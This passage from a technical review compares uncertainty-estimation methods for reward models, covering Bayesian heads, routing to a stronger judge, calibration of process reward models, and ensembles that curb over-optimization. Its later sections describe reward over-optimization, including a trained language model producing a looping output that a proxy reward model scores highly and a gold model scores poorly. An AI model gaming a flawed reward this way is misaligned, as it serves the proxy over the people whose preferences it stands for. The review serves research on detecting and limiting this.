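| 80% accurate, useful uncertainty | 60 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 80% accurate, no uncertainty | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 80% accurate, confident on half the pairs regardless of correctness | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 90% accurate, no uncertainty | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

At equal accuracy, useful uncertainty raises the score with α = 0.2 from 0.40 to 0.58, and uninformative uncertainty lowers it to 0.20, as it should. But the 90% accurate model, which expresses no uncertainty, scores higher than the model with useful uncertainty, so a higher ranking score doesn't necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates. The comparison would be easier to interpret if each method's score appeared next to the same model's score with u set to zero.

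The score also rewards narrow intervals. At 80% accuracy, making one more prediction confident raises the score if the model is right on such pairs more than 70% of the time (0.84 / (0.84 + 0.36)). Average accuracy is above that threshold, so a method with uninformative uncertainty estimates would score best with intervals so narrow that every prediction counted as confident.

### What the comparison found

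*RewardUQ* reports its scores only in charts, and neither its project page nor the guide to its code gives the numbers. Its written findings therefore show which methods did better but not by how much.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most experiments. It fell behind the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback, so *RewardUQ* does not recommend a single method. The researchers tuned every method on UltraFeedback. The hyperparameters they list differ by starting model but not by training set, so the methods apparently kept their UltraFeedback values on the other two datasets. The small heads, which have three hyperparameters to the Bayesian head's two, may therefore do well only when tuned for the dataset they are trained on.

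The starting model made the largest difference. Both frozen-backbone methods did much better on Skywork's reward models than on the generic Qwen3 models. On Qwen3 they fell behind LoRA adapters and dropout, which train the model itself and so can learn features that the generic embedding lacks. Most earlier studies used generic starting models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that those studies could have done better with a model already trained to predict rewards.

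That is good advice for building a reward model, but weaker evidence about uncertainty. The Skywork models were more accurate, and the ranking score rises with accuracy even when the uncertainty is uninformative. The Bayesian head's uncertainty is also based directly on only the comparisons used to train the head. With UltraFeedback, the earlier evidence is about 400 times as large as that training set, but it affects the uncertainty only through the embedding.

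Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but the confident-false rate did not fall as quickly as the confident-true rate rose.

Calibration was similar across methods, with an expected calibration error below 0.10 in nearly all settings. The bound calibration error, which is positive when the observed frequency of a preference falls outside the predicted bounds, was typically below 0.04. The main exception was the small-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where this error rose sharply. *RewardUQ* suggests overfitting as the cause.

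The similarity is weak evidence of which method has the better uncertainty estimates. Part of it comes from the tuning, which excluded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01. Wide bounds also keep the bound error low, and a method that always gave bounds of 0% and 100% would have a bound error of zero. The bounds in this comparison tend to be wide because they combine the separate uncertainties of the two scores, including any part that cancels when the responses are compared.

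### How fair is the comparison?

The methods' interval widths depend on a multiplier, β, that differs between them. It is 2 for the small heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head, and *RewardUQ* gives no value for the LoRA adapters. Suppose two responses differ by 1.0 in score and each has an uncertainty of 0.3. With β = 2, the intervals overlap unless the scores differ by more than 1.2, so the prediction is unconfident. The same prediction is confident with β = 0.5, which lowers that threshold to 0.3.

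Different multipliers can be reasonable, because standard deviations across heads and from a Laplace approximation may be on different scales. But the listed searches do not include the multiplier β, so a method could lose because its multiplier was poorly chosen, even if its uncertainties ranked the pairs better. The area under the ROC curve would avoid this problem, because multiplying every uncertainty by the same number leaves it unchanged. The Bayesian head's intervals are also very narrow if read literally. For a normal distribution, an interval of half a standard deviation on each side covers the true value 38% of the time, compared with 95% for two standard deviations.

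The Bayesian head's printed formulas have another scaling problem. They use the same λ in training and in the matrix H, but the training loss averages over the n comparisons, so the λ in H should be n times the training λ. With 62,000 comparisons, the printed formula overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 250 (the square root of n) in any direction that no comparison covers. Leaving out the comparison weights understates the uncertainty in well-covered directions. If the code follows these formulas, the Bayesian head exaggerates the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar features. This could help it flag unusual responses, or it could lower its confidence in many correct predictions.

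The methods were also not all tested on the same models. LoRA adapters and dropout needed more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. On the other four of the ten starting models, the Bayesian head was compared only with the small heads. *RewardUQ* reports that both frozen-backbone methods did worse than adapters and dropout on the three small Qwen3 models. If that holds for each of those models, the Bayesian head could have beaten all three other methods only on the three small Skywork models.

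Dropout also differs from the other methods in its reward, which comes from a policy trained by DPO. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models generalized poorly to the older human-preference test sets and varied more in performance than ordinary reward models. A gap between dropout and the small heads could therefore come from DPO rather than from the uncertainty estimate. A fairer test would apply dropout to an ordinary reward model and compare it with an ensemble of the same kind of model.

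The results don't cover ensembles of complete reward models, epistemic neural networks with separate prior networks, or Laplace approximations over LoRA adapters. They therefore don't show how much accuracy or useful uncertainty a developer loses by choosing a low-compute ensemble over a full one.

### Possible overlap with the test pairs

The first version of Skywork's public training dataset overlapped with RewardBench. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert counted 673 RewardBench prompts that shared a run of at least seven words with a prompt in that dataset. That is more than a fifth of the benchmark, and 530 of the matches were in mathematics or code. Skywork then removed 4,957 overlapping pairs and released a second version, according to the dataset card *Skywork Reward Preference 80K*, as reposted by 5radar. *RewardUQ* trained on this second version, so the known overlap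 should not affect that part of the comparison.

The Skywork starting models are harder to check because the company has not released their training data. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, used JudgeBench, another test for reward models, to look for indirect signs of overfitting. JudgeBench's 154 knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters. This should not change which response is correct.

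The accuracy of Skywork's best Llama-based model fell by 13.6 points. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version, which *RewardUQ* used, fell by 5.9 points, about the same as for Skywork's older reward models. The clearest sign of overfitting therefore comes from a model outside the comparison, on a different benchmark. The starting models' training data may still overlap with RewardBench. This would exaggerate the benefit of starting from a Skywork model, but it would not obviously favour the Bayesian head over the small heads, since both use the same frozen embeddings.

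High accuracy also makes uncertainty methods hard to compare. According to Wang, Skywork's best Llama-based model reached 97.8% on RewardBench, which would leave about 66 errors among 2,985 pairs. With so few errors, a few dozen wrong labels could determine which method appears best. A harder benchmark would provide more real errors to detect. Models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2*, which uses new human-written prompts instead of prompts from existing evaluations.

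### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide which pairs to send to a slower but more accurate judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this with the spectral-normalized Gaussian process, a method that *RewardUQ* leaves out.

Their model reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs the margin between the responses directly. This avoids the arbitrary constant in single scores, and the uncertainty belongs to the pair. The backbone turns the pair into an embedding h, and a fixed random layer turns h into 4,096 cosine features, φ. A linear layer on φ gives the margin g. The uncertainty comes from the Laplace formula with φ in place of the difference between two embeddings, this time with the comparison weights included:

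u = √(1 + 10 × φᵀH⁻¹φ)

final margin = g / u

The uncertainty u is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and grows for unfamiliar ones. Dividing g by u pulls unfamiliar predictions towards 50%. If g is 2, the model predicts a preference with 88% probability when u is 1 and 81% when u is 1.4. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs, which makes distance in the embedding a better guide to how unusual a pair is. Xu and colleagues applied it only near the end of the network.

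They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs with human labels. The uncertainty layer lowered accuracy on RewardBench slightly, to 87.3% from 87.7% for an ordinary version. They also tested on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to mislead models that score responses by style. They sent pairs with an uncertainty above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In the control condition, they sent it the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

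| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

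Selecting pairs by uncertainty was clearly better than selecting them at random. On RewardBench, sending the judge 42.5% of the pairs, selected by uncertainty, achieved 86% of the improvement from judging every pair, compared with 36% for random selection. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of the pairs achieved 69% of the improvement with uncertainty and 45% with random selection.

The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder, but selecting pairs by uncertainty still did better than selecting them at random when both had equal time. On RewardBench, uncertainty selection reached 90.6% in about 540 seconds, while random selection reached 89.1%.

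A modest ability to detect errors was enough for these gains. Xu and colleagues report rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. These look weaker than the 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found, but the figures are not directly comparable, because Gleave and Irving measured the size of each error and Xu and colleagues recorded only whether each prediction was right. For a right-or-wrong outcome with error rate e, the correlation between uncertainty and error is

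(2 × ROC area − 1) × √(3e(1 − e))

The correlations therefore correspond to ROC areas of roughly 0.69 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. RM-Bench has the stronger correlation but the smaller area because the model makes more errors there, which raises the maximum possible correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome.

Some of the gain may come from choosing subjects rather than pairs within a subject. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, the judge was barely more accurate than the reward model (92.0% against 91.2%), but in mathematics it was far more accurate (95.7% against 59.5%). A rule that sent the judge mathematics pairs and no safety pairs would also beat random choice, even if it chose among the mathematics pairs at random. Xu and colleagues do not report how many pairs from each subject went to the judge.

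The Chat pairs on RewardBench give better evidence that the uncertainty works within a subject. The reward model was right on 95.8% of them and the judge on 95.5%, so sending more Chat pairs to the judge would not by itself raise accuracy. Routing by uncertainty at the lowest threshold raised it to 98.3%. On the 358 pairs, that is about 6 errors, compared with 15 for the reward model alone and about 16 for the judge alone. The routing must have sent the judge pairs that the reward model got wrong and the judge got right, though the numbers are small.

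A further control would be to send the judge the pairs with the smallest predicted margins, where the predicted preference is near 50%. An ordinary reward model can identify these pairs without a Gaussian process. Xu and colleagues argue that a judge is less useful on such pairs because raters may disagree about them, but they did not test this alternative or compare the Gaussian process with ensembles or dropout. Their results support using uncertainty to choose pairs for a judge, but do not show that the Gaussian process works better than the other methods.

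The combined system brought smaller benefits when used to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model trained without DeepSeek-R1 won 28.1% of comparisons against an older GPT-4. Sending DeepSeek-R1 about 18% of the training pairs, chosen by uncertainty, raised this to 29.8%, while choosing pairs at random gave 28.5%. The confidence intervals extend about two points on each side, so the difference could be due to chance. Choosing by uncertainty also beat random choice at the two other thresholds, and at all three on AlpacaEval 2.0, but the results on MT-Bench were mixed.

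### The missing test on expert labels

Neither study tested uncertainty against the judgements of doctors, lawyers or other specialists. *RewardUQ*'s review of earlier work cites no such test either, and even the studies that compared several methods measured only downstream performance. The Bayesian head's lead on RewardBench is therefore not evidence that it would lead on medical or legal answers.

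The result may not carry over to expert-labelled pairs, because the curators of RewardBench selected pairs with a clear answer and experts often disagree. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed only weakly about responses to mental-health prompts. The ranking score is poorly suited to such cases. Suppose that 60% of specialists prefer response A to response B, and that a reward model predicts this split exactly. Its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, so the intervals don't overlap and the prediction counts as confident. But if each test label comes from one specialist, 40% of such predictions will count as confident and wrong. Even though the model predicts the split correctly, these predictions lower its ranking score if its overall accuracy is 80%, because 60% is below the 70% bar.

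A better test would use several expert labels for each pair and compare the predicted probability with the share of experts who chose A. Gleave and Irving measured error this way, but with a gold model's probabilities instead of experts. Using real experts would be expensive. Even with ten independent experts per pair, an estimated preference of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so an experimenter would need many pairs to tell a reward model's errors from noise in the labels.

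## What happens when the truth is a checkable answer?

Repeated labels from experts are expensive, but in mathematics a program can compare any number of final answers with an answer key. Researchers have used such checks to test process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the finished response. These models often greatly overestimate the chance of success, and calibration removes much of the error. The tests provide much less evidence about whether ensembles, dropout or Laplace approximations can identify the wrong scores.

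### A success rate for every step

A process reward model takes a problem and the steps written so far, and gives the latest step a score between 0 and 1. Some developers train it to predict whether the step is correct. Others train it to predict the success probability, the chance that a language model (the solver) continuing from that point will reach the right answer. The two can differ widely. For example, a correct first step on a very hard problem may have a success probability of 5%.

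An experimenter measures the success probability by having the solver complete the solution N times from the same point and counting the K completions with the right answer. If 3 of 8 are right, the success rate is 0.375, so a score of 0.90 for that step is too high by 0.525. The Brier score averages the squared errors, and this step's squared error is 0.276. Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of at most 0.25.

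The success rate is an estimate. With 8 completions and a true probability of 0.5, its standard error is 0.18. This noise adds at most 0.03 to the Brier score.

### How far do scores overestimate success?

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with six solvers. They used the 500 competition problems in MATH500 and 60 harder ones from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives each solver's single-attempt accuracy and the reward model's Brier score before and after calibration.

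| Solver | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 Brier score | AIME accuracy | AIME Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 → 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.205 → 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 → 0.041 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.161 → 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.154 → 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 → 0.073 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.148 → 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 → 0.069 |
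| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.101 → 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 → 0.072 |

Before calibration, overestimates account for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and over 96% on AIME. The error is larger on the harder problems for every solver except Llama-3.2-1B.

Park and colleagues also conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker solvers. This holds on MATH500, where the Brier score falls steadily as solver accuracy rises. On AIME the pattern roughly reverses, and the error is smallest for the weakest solver and largest for the strongest. The reward model may give low scores to the weakest solver's visibly poor steps but overrate a better solver's plausible steps that still lead to a wrong answer.

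Some of the overestimation comes from reading the score as a forecast of whether the solver will succeed. According to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, the developers of this reward model used a language model to find the first wrong step in each solution and filtered out unreliable success-rate labels. A score of 0.95 can be a good judgement of a correct step even if a weak solver continuing from that step would succeed far less than 95% of the time. The reward model also has no information about which solver will continue the solution.

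### Calibration by quantile regression

Park and colleagues calibrated the reward model for each solver, using 500 other problems and that solver's own completions. They replaced the single score with three outputs that estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. For the quantile β, the training loss is

β × (amount by which the prediction is too low) + (1 − β) × (amount by which it is too high)

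For any one prediction, only one of the two amounts is above zero. At β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high adds 0.18 to the loss, while one that is 0.2 too low adds 0.02. Training therefore lowers this output until the measured success rate falls below it only about 10% of the time.

After calibration, the average Brier score across the six solvers fell from 0.168 to 0.095 on MATH500 and from 0.307 to 0.056 on AIME. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of those problems, so always predicting zero would give a Brier score of roughly 0.004 or less. The calibrated score of 0.003 for this solver is no evidence that the reward model can distinguish promising steps from hopeless ones.

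Park and colleagues compared quantile regression with three simpler methods. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, isotonic regression fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones, and histogram binning replaces each score with the average success rate of its bin. Quantile regression had the lowest calibration error in their charts. The simpler methods often helped with weak solvers, whose success the reward model consistently overestimates, but they typically failed on AIME. These methods give every step with a score of 0.9 the same new score, however hard the problem is, whereas quantile regression can also use the text.

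Calibration matters most when a developer uses the score as a probability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. That is 2 attempts at p = 0.9 and 44 at p = 0.1. With uncalibrated scores on MATH500, this rule gave about one attempt per problem of a possible 64, so accuracy was almost the same as with a single attempt. With the calibrated 10% quantile, Llama-3.2-1B reached 46.2% accuracy using 64% of the allowed attempts, compared with 47.6% using all of them.

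### Is a predicted spread an uncertainty estimate?

The Brier scores above test only the median prediction. They show that calibration improves a single score, but they don't show whether the gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles is wider where the median is wrong.

The gap also differs from disagreement within an ensemble. It reflects how much success rates vary among training steps that the reward model treats as similar. More data won't necessarily reduce this variation, and nothing in the loss makes the gap widen on unfamiliar problems.

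Two later methods also train one model to predict a spread. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) learn a function that outputs any requested quantile. Its 90% quantile can never fall below its 80% quantile, which can happen when quantiles are trained separately. They report better calibration than quantile regression when the reward model already ranks solutions well. However, their Brier scores use the mean of the predicted distribution for their method but the median for quantile regression, which favours their method. Suppose ten steps look alike, but six have a success rate of 0 and four have a success rate of 1. Predicting the median, 0, gives a Brier score of 0.40, while predicting the mean, 0.4, gives 0.24, even though both come from the same distribution.

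*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BetaPRM, a model that predicts a mean μ and a concentration κ for each step. The success probability is modeled as a draw from a Beta distribution with standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). For μ = 0.5, this is 0.29 at κ = 2 and 0.05 at κ = 99. Training maximizes the probability of the observed number of successes, K, which allows the true probability to differ from 0.5 even when K is 8 out of 16. Penalizing uncertain steps when selecting among 16 solutions raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over an ordinary process reward model. This tests the uncertainty estimates only indirectly, and the gain combines the effects of the penalty and a different training loss.

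### When the solver changes

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a score's error into two parts:

score − q_new = (score − q_old) + (q_old − q_new)

Here q_old is the success probability of the solver that produced the training labels, and q_new is that of the solver now in use. If the score is 0.85, q_old is 0.75 and q_new is 0.40, the total error is 0.45, of which 0.10 comes from the reward model and 0.35 from the change of solver. The members of an ensemble trained on the old solver's completions could all predict 0.75, and their agreement would not reveal the 0.35 error. More labels from the old solver would not reduce that error, just as more ratings would not remove a bias that all raters share.

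Qiao and colleagues first kept the solver the same to isolate the reward model's own error. The errors were spread around zero on familiar problems and were much larger on geometry problems left out of training. When they switched to a weaker solver with 2 billion parameters, the scores became too high on average even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones. The result on unfamiliar problems mixes both sources of error, because the problems and the solver changed together. Measuring both solvers' success rates from the same steps would separate the two sources.

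### Weighting the members of an ensemble

Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, addresses both parts of the error. It has 20 heads with fixed random prior networks on one trained backbone. A small belief network learns from held-out success counts how much weight to give each head on each step. The method then multiplies each head's weight by e^(−score/0.05), which strongly favours low scores. If two equally weighted heads give 0.9 and 0.7, the higher-scoring head keeps 2% of the weight and the final score is 0.704. If both give 0.9, the score stays at 0.9. The correction for a weaker solver therefore works only where the heads disagree, and a change of solver may not make them disagree.

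The researchers tested the method on 1,000 steps from each of four benchmarks with questions about images. They generated 16 completions per step with the solver InternVL3-8B and used a language model to compare the answers with the answer key. The table gives average Brier scores. For the lower five rows, they also trained the method on held-out completions from InternVL3-8B.

| Method | Labels from the test solver | Brier score |
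|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | no | 0.209 |
| BetaPRM | no | 0.225 |
| BayesianPRM | no | 0.173 |
| Histogram binning | yes | 0.279 |
| Temperature scaling | yes | 0.260 |
| Isotonic regression | yes | 0.237 |
| Quantile regression | yes | 0.167 |
| BayesianPRM | yes | 0.123 |

BayesianPRM did best in both groups. It also had the lowest Brier score with a different solver, Qwen3-VL-8B, at 0.221 compared with 0.249 for the ordinary model. But labels from the right solver mattered about as much as the method. These labels lowered BayesianPRM's Brier score from 0.173 to 0.123, and quantile regression with them slightly beat BayesianPRM without them. The three simple methods also had these labels but did worse than the uncalibrated model, probably because corrections fitted to the training problems did not carry over to the benchmarks.

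These results concern the accuracy of the final score. Qiao and colleagues do not report whether disagreement among the heads predicts error, or give a Brier score for a plain average of the heads. They test the plain average only on choosing the best of 16 solutions, where its accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary model and 56.5% for BayesianPRM. Most of BayesianPRM's 1.5-point gain over the ordinary model therefore came from weighting the heads, not from having 20 of them.

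BayesianPRM achieved an F1 score of 62.2 at detecting errors on 26,950 human labels of individual steps, compared with 59.8 for the ordinary model. F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of flagged steps that are real errors. All the models used the same cut-off of 0.8, so some of the gain could come from BayesianPRM giving lower scores rather than ranking steps better.

### Uncertainty in a written judgement

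In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), Ye, Melo and colleagues directly tested whether uncertainty predicts mistakes, but with a different kind of reward model. They prompted a 72-billion-parameter language model to write a short rationale for each step and then judge whether the step contained an error. The test had 1,152 human-labelled steps, 129 of them with errors.

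Their method, CoT Entropy, samples ten rationales, averages the verdict probabilities and computes the entropy, which is highest when the average is 50%. They compared it with three other approaches. SEU measures how much the sampled responses differ in meaning, using one of two embedding models. P(True) is the language model's estimate of how likely its own verdict is to be right. Naive entropy uses the probabilities of all the words in the response, including those in the rationale.

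| Method | ROC area | Average F1 on the steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 | 0.50 |
| SEU with MiniLM | 0.661 | 0.43 |
| SEU with NV-Embed | 0.616 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.521 | 0.40 |
| Naive entropy | 0.408 | 0.38 |
| P(True) | 0.329 | 0.43 |

The last column, calculated from their summary measure, averages over keeping the most certain 30% to 100% of the steps. CoT Entropy scores best on both measures, though only narrowly in ROC area. P(True) ranks the steps largely in reverse, so flipping its ranking would give a ROC area of 0.671, almost as high as the best method's.

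The ROC area is a poor guide here because most of the model's mistakes were false alarms. Its verdicts were right 77% of the time, while always answering "no error" would be right 89% of the time. The reported accuracy and F1 imply about 218 false alarms and 42 missed errors. Distrusting every "error" verdict would therefore give an ROC area of about 0.87. That rule would be useless for finding errors because it would discard every alarm, and the F1 column doesn't reward it.

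Ye and colleagues also split the entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The epistemic part predicted mistakes better than the aleatoric part and almost as well as the total. However, their epistemic part measures how much the verdict varies between rationales from one model with fixed weights. An ensemble varies the weights instead, so the result does not show that ensemble disagreement would work as well.

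### Methods without a direct comparison

A search found no study comparing deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace approximations on step-labelled mathematics, apart from work that includes RewardBench's reasoning pairs. Park and colleagues suggest dropout and deep ensembles for future work, as well as extending their approach to code. None of these studies of process reward models tested on code.

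The closest evidence for ensembles is indirect. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* used disagreement between heads on a shared backbone to choose which solutions to label. The resulting reward model got better at finding the first wrong step as the number of heads increased, up to about 32. The improvement may have come from better uncertainty estimates, but adding heads also makes the average prediction more stable.

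A direct comparison would involve training each method on the same success counts and measuring the rank correlation between its uncertainty and its error on new steps. The solver would have to stay the same at first, because changing it would add errors that no ensemble trained on the old labels can be expected to detect. Park and colleagues have published problems, partial solutions and measured success rates that could supply much of the data.

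## Which methods limit over-optimization as judged by a gold reward model?

Penalties based on full ensembles, LoRA ensembles and Laplace approximations have each reduced over-optimization in experiments with a gold reward model. None of these experiments compares all three, and they test the uncertainty estimates only indirectly. In best-of-n sampling, most of an ensemble's benefit seems to come from averaging its members' scores rather than using their disagreement. Using disagreement helps more in reinforcement learning, which can move a language model much further from its starting point.

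### How the test works

A gold model labels pairs of responses, and the experimenter trains proxy reward models on those labels. A best-of-n sampler or a reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes the proxy's score, usually minus a penalty for uncertainty, and the gold model scores the resulting responses. Without a penalty, the gold score typically rises at first and then falls while the proxy's score keeps rising.

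Yang and colleagues give an extreme example of over-optimization in their 2024 work on Bayesian reward models. They trained a language model for too long against a small proxy reward model, then asked it for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It produced a loop of phrases about ensuring integrity, compliance and quality. The proxy scored this output at 7.1 and the gold model scored it at −0.9.

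Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r_1 to r_k of an ensemble's k members into one reward R:

mean: R = (1/k) × Σ r_i

worst case: R = the lowest r_i

variance penalty: R = mean − λ × (1/k) × Σ (r_i − mean)²

The developer chooses λ. In the table, λ is 0.5, and response B exploits a flaw in one of the five members.

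| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 0.9, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 3.2 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The mean ranks B higher, while the two cautious rules rank A higher. But if all five members had the flaw and gave B a score of 3.2, the variance would be zero and every rule would rank B higher.

Worst-case scoring has no λ to tune, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten averages 1.54 below. The best λ for the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. The arbitrary constants in the members' scores distort both rules, though they do not change how the mean ranks responses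 to the same prompt. Coste and colleagues do not describe a centring step like the one Eisenstein and colleagues used.

Experimenters measure how hard they have optimized by the KL divergence between the new distribution of responses and the starting model's. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0 for n = 1, 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. Raising the result by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many responses. According to Yang and colleagues, later work showed that the formula is only an upper bound.

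An experimenter can reuse the same N responses to a prompt to estimate the expected gold score of best-of-n sampling for every n up to N. If the responses are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the response in position i has the highest score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible sets of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2, the top response is selected half the time, the next a third of the time, the next a sixth and the lowest never. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities and adding them gives the expected gold score. When n equals N, there is only one possible set, so the last point on the curve depends on a single response per prompt.

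### Why a penalty must beat the plain mean

An ensemble can help even if its disagreement is useless, because an average of several noisy scores is more accurate than one score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, analyse a simplified model in which the true reward and the proxy's errors both follow bell curves. On average, the response with the highest proxy score achieves this fraction of the highest true reward available:

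1 / √(1 + E/T)

E is the variance of the errors and T is the variance of the true reward. If E equals T, the fraction is 71%. If five ensemble members each have errors of this size, and their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging their scores lowers E to 0.6 × T and raises the fraction to 79%, without using their disagreement.

The true reward never falls in this model as n grows, so the model leaves out the worst part of over-optimization. A fall requires something like rare responses with very large errors. Averaging reduces these errors too. If one of five ensemble members gives a response an undeserved bonus of 10, the mean rises by only 2. But a sampler that draws enough responses will eventually find some with such a bonus, and a penalty on disagreement could then rule them out.

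Only a gain over the plain mean of the same ensemble is therefore evidence that the disagreement helped.

### Full ensembles with and without label noise

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on human preferences. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five complete reward models, trained on the same responses to 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the head's starting weights and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

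They optimized using either best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, or 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model in small steps.

In best-of-n sampling with clean labels, all three rules (the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty) raised the final gold score of the 44-million-parameter proxies by up to about 30% over a single reward model. None of them over-optimized, but Coste and colleagues found over-optimization hard to provoke with clean labels at the values of n they had the compute to test, so the clean-label test could hardly distinguish the rules. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%, and only the mean over-optimized.

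These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward has no natural zero. A rise in the gold score from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but if every gold score were higher by 1, the same rise would be a gain of 21%. Win rates avoid this problem. The table shows how often the ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single reward model's response, with 25% label noise. An ensemble with no advantage would have a win rate of 50%.

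| Optimizer | Parameters per reward model | Plain mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain with the smallest reward models and over 90% with the other two sizes. With PPO, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the gain with the smallest models and about half with the other two sizes. Each comparison uses only one ensemble, so the split could change with another.

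The optimizers plausibly differ because best-of-n can only choose among responses that the starting model already writes, whereas PPO can train the language model to exploit the same flaw in every response. Under PPO with noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximized the ensemble mean, but only to about 1.2 times with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving towards responses on which the members disagreed.

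Under PPO, the cautious rules stopped over-optimization only when combined with a small KL penalty. This penalty subtracts a multiple of log(π/π_start) from the reward, where π and π_start are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to the response. A weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced the gold reward.

This is some evidence that an uncertainty penalty does more than restrain the optimizer. A KL penalty also restrains the optimizer but ignores disagreement, and it did worse. However, that comparison is with a single reward model, so averaging may explain part of the difference. For the plain mean with noisy labels, the best KL weight was 0.1. Coste and colleagues chose these weights using the final gold score, which a developer without a gold model cannot do.

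Ensembles of four or five members worked better than ensembles of three, with little difference between four and five. The benefits also held with 35% label noise and over 10,000 steps of PPO. Validation loss would not have identified the safest single reward model. Among the five trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss was not over-optimized, while others with lower losses were.

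### Do heads on a shared backbone work as well?

Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about shared-backbone ensembles. Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang group that proposed AdvPO) compared ensembles of three complete models, three linear heads and three LoRA adapters, all built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting responses with those of a GPT-3 baseline, so this was not strictly a gold-model test.

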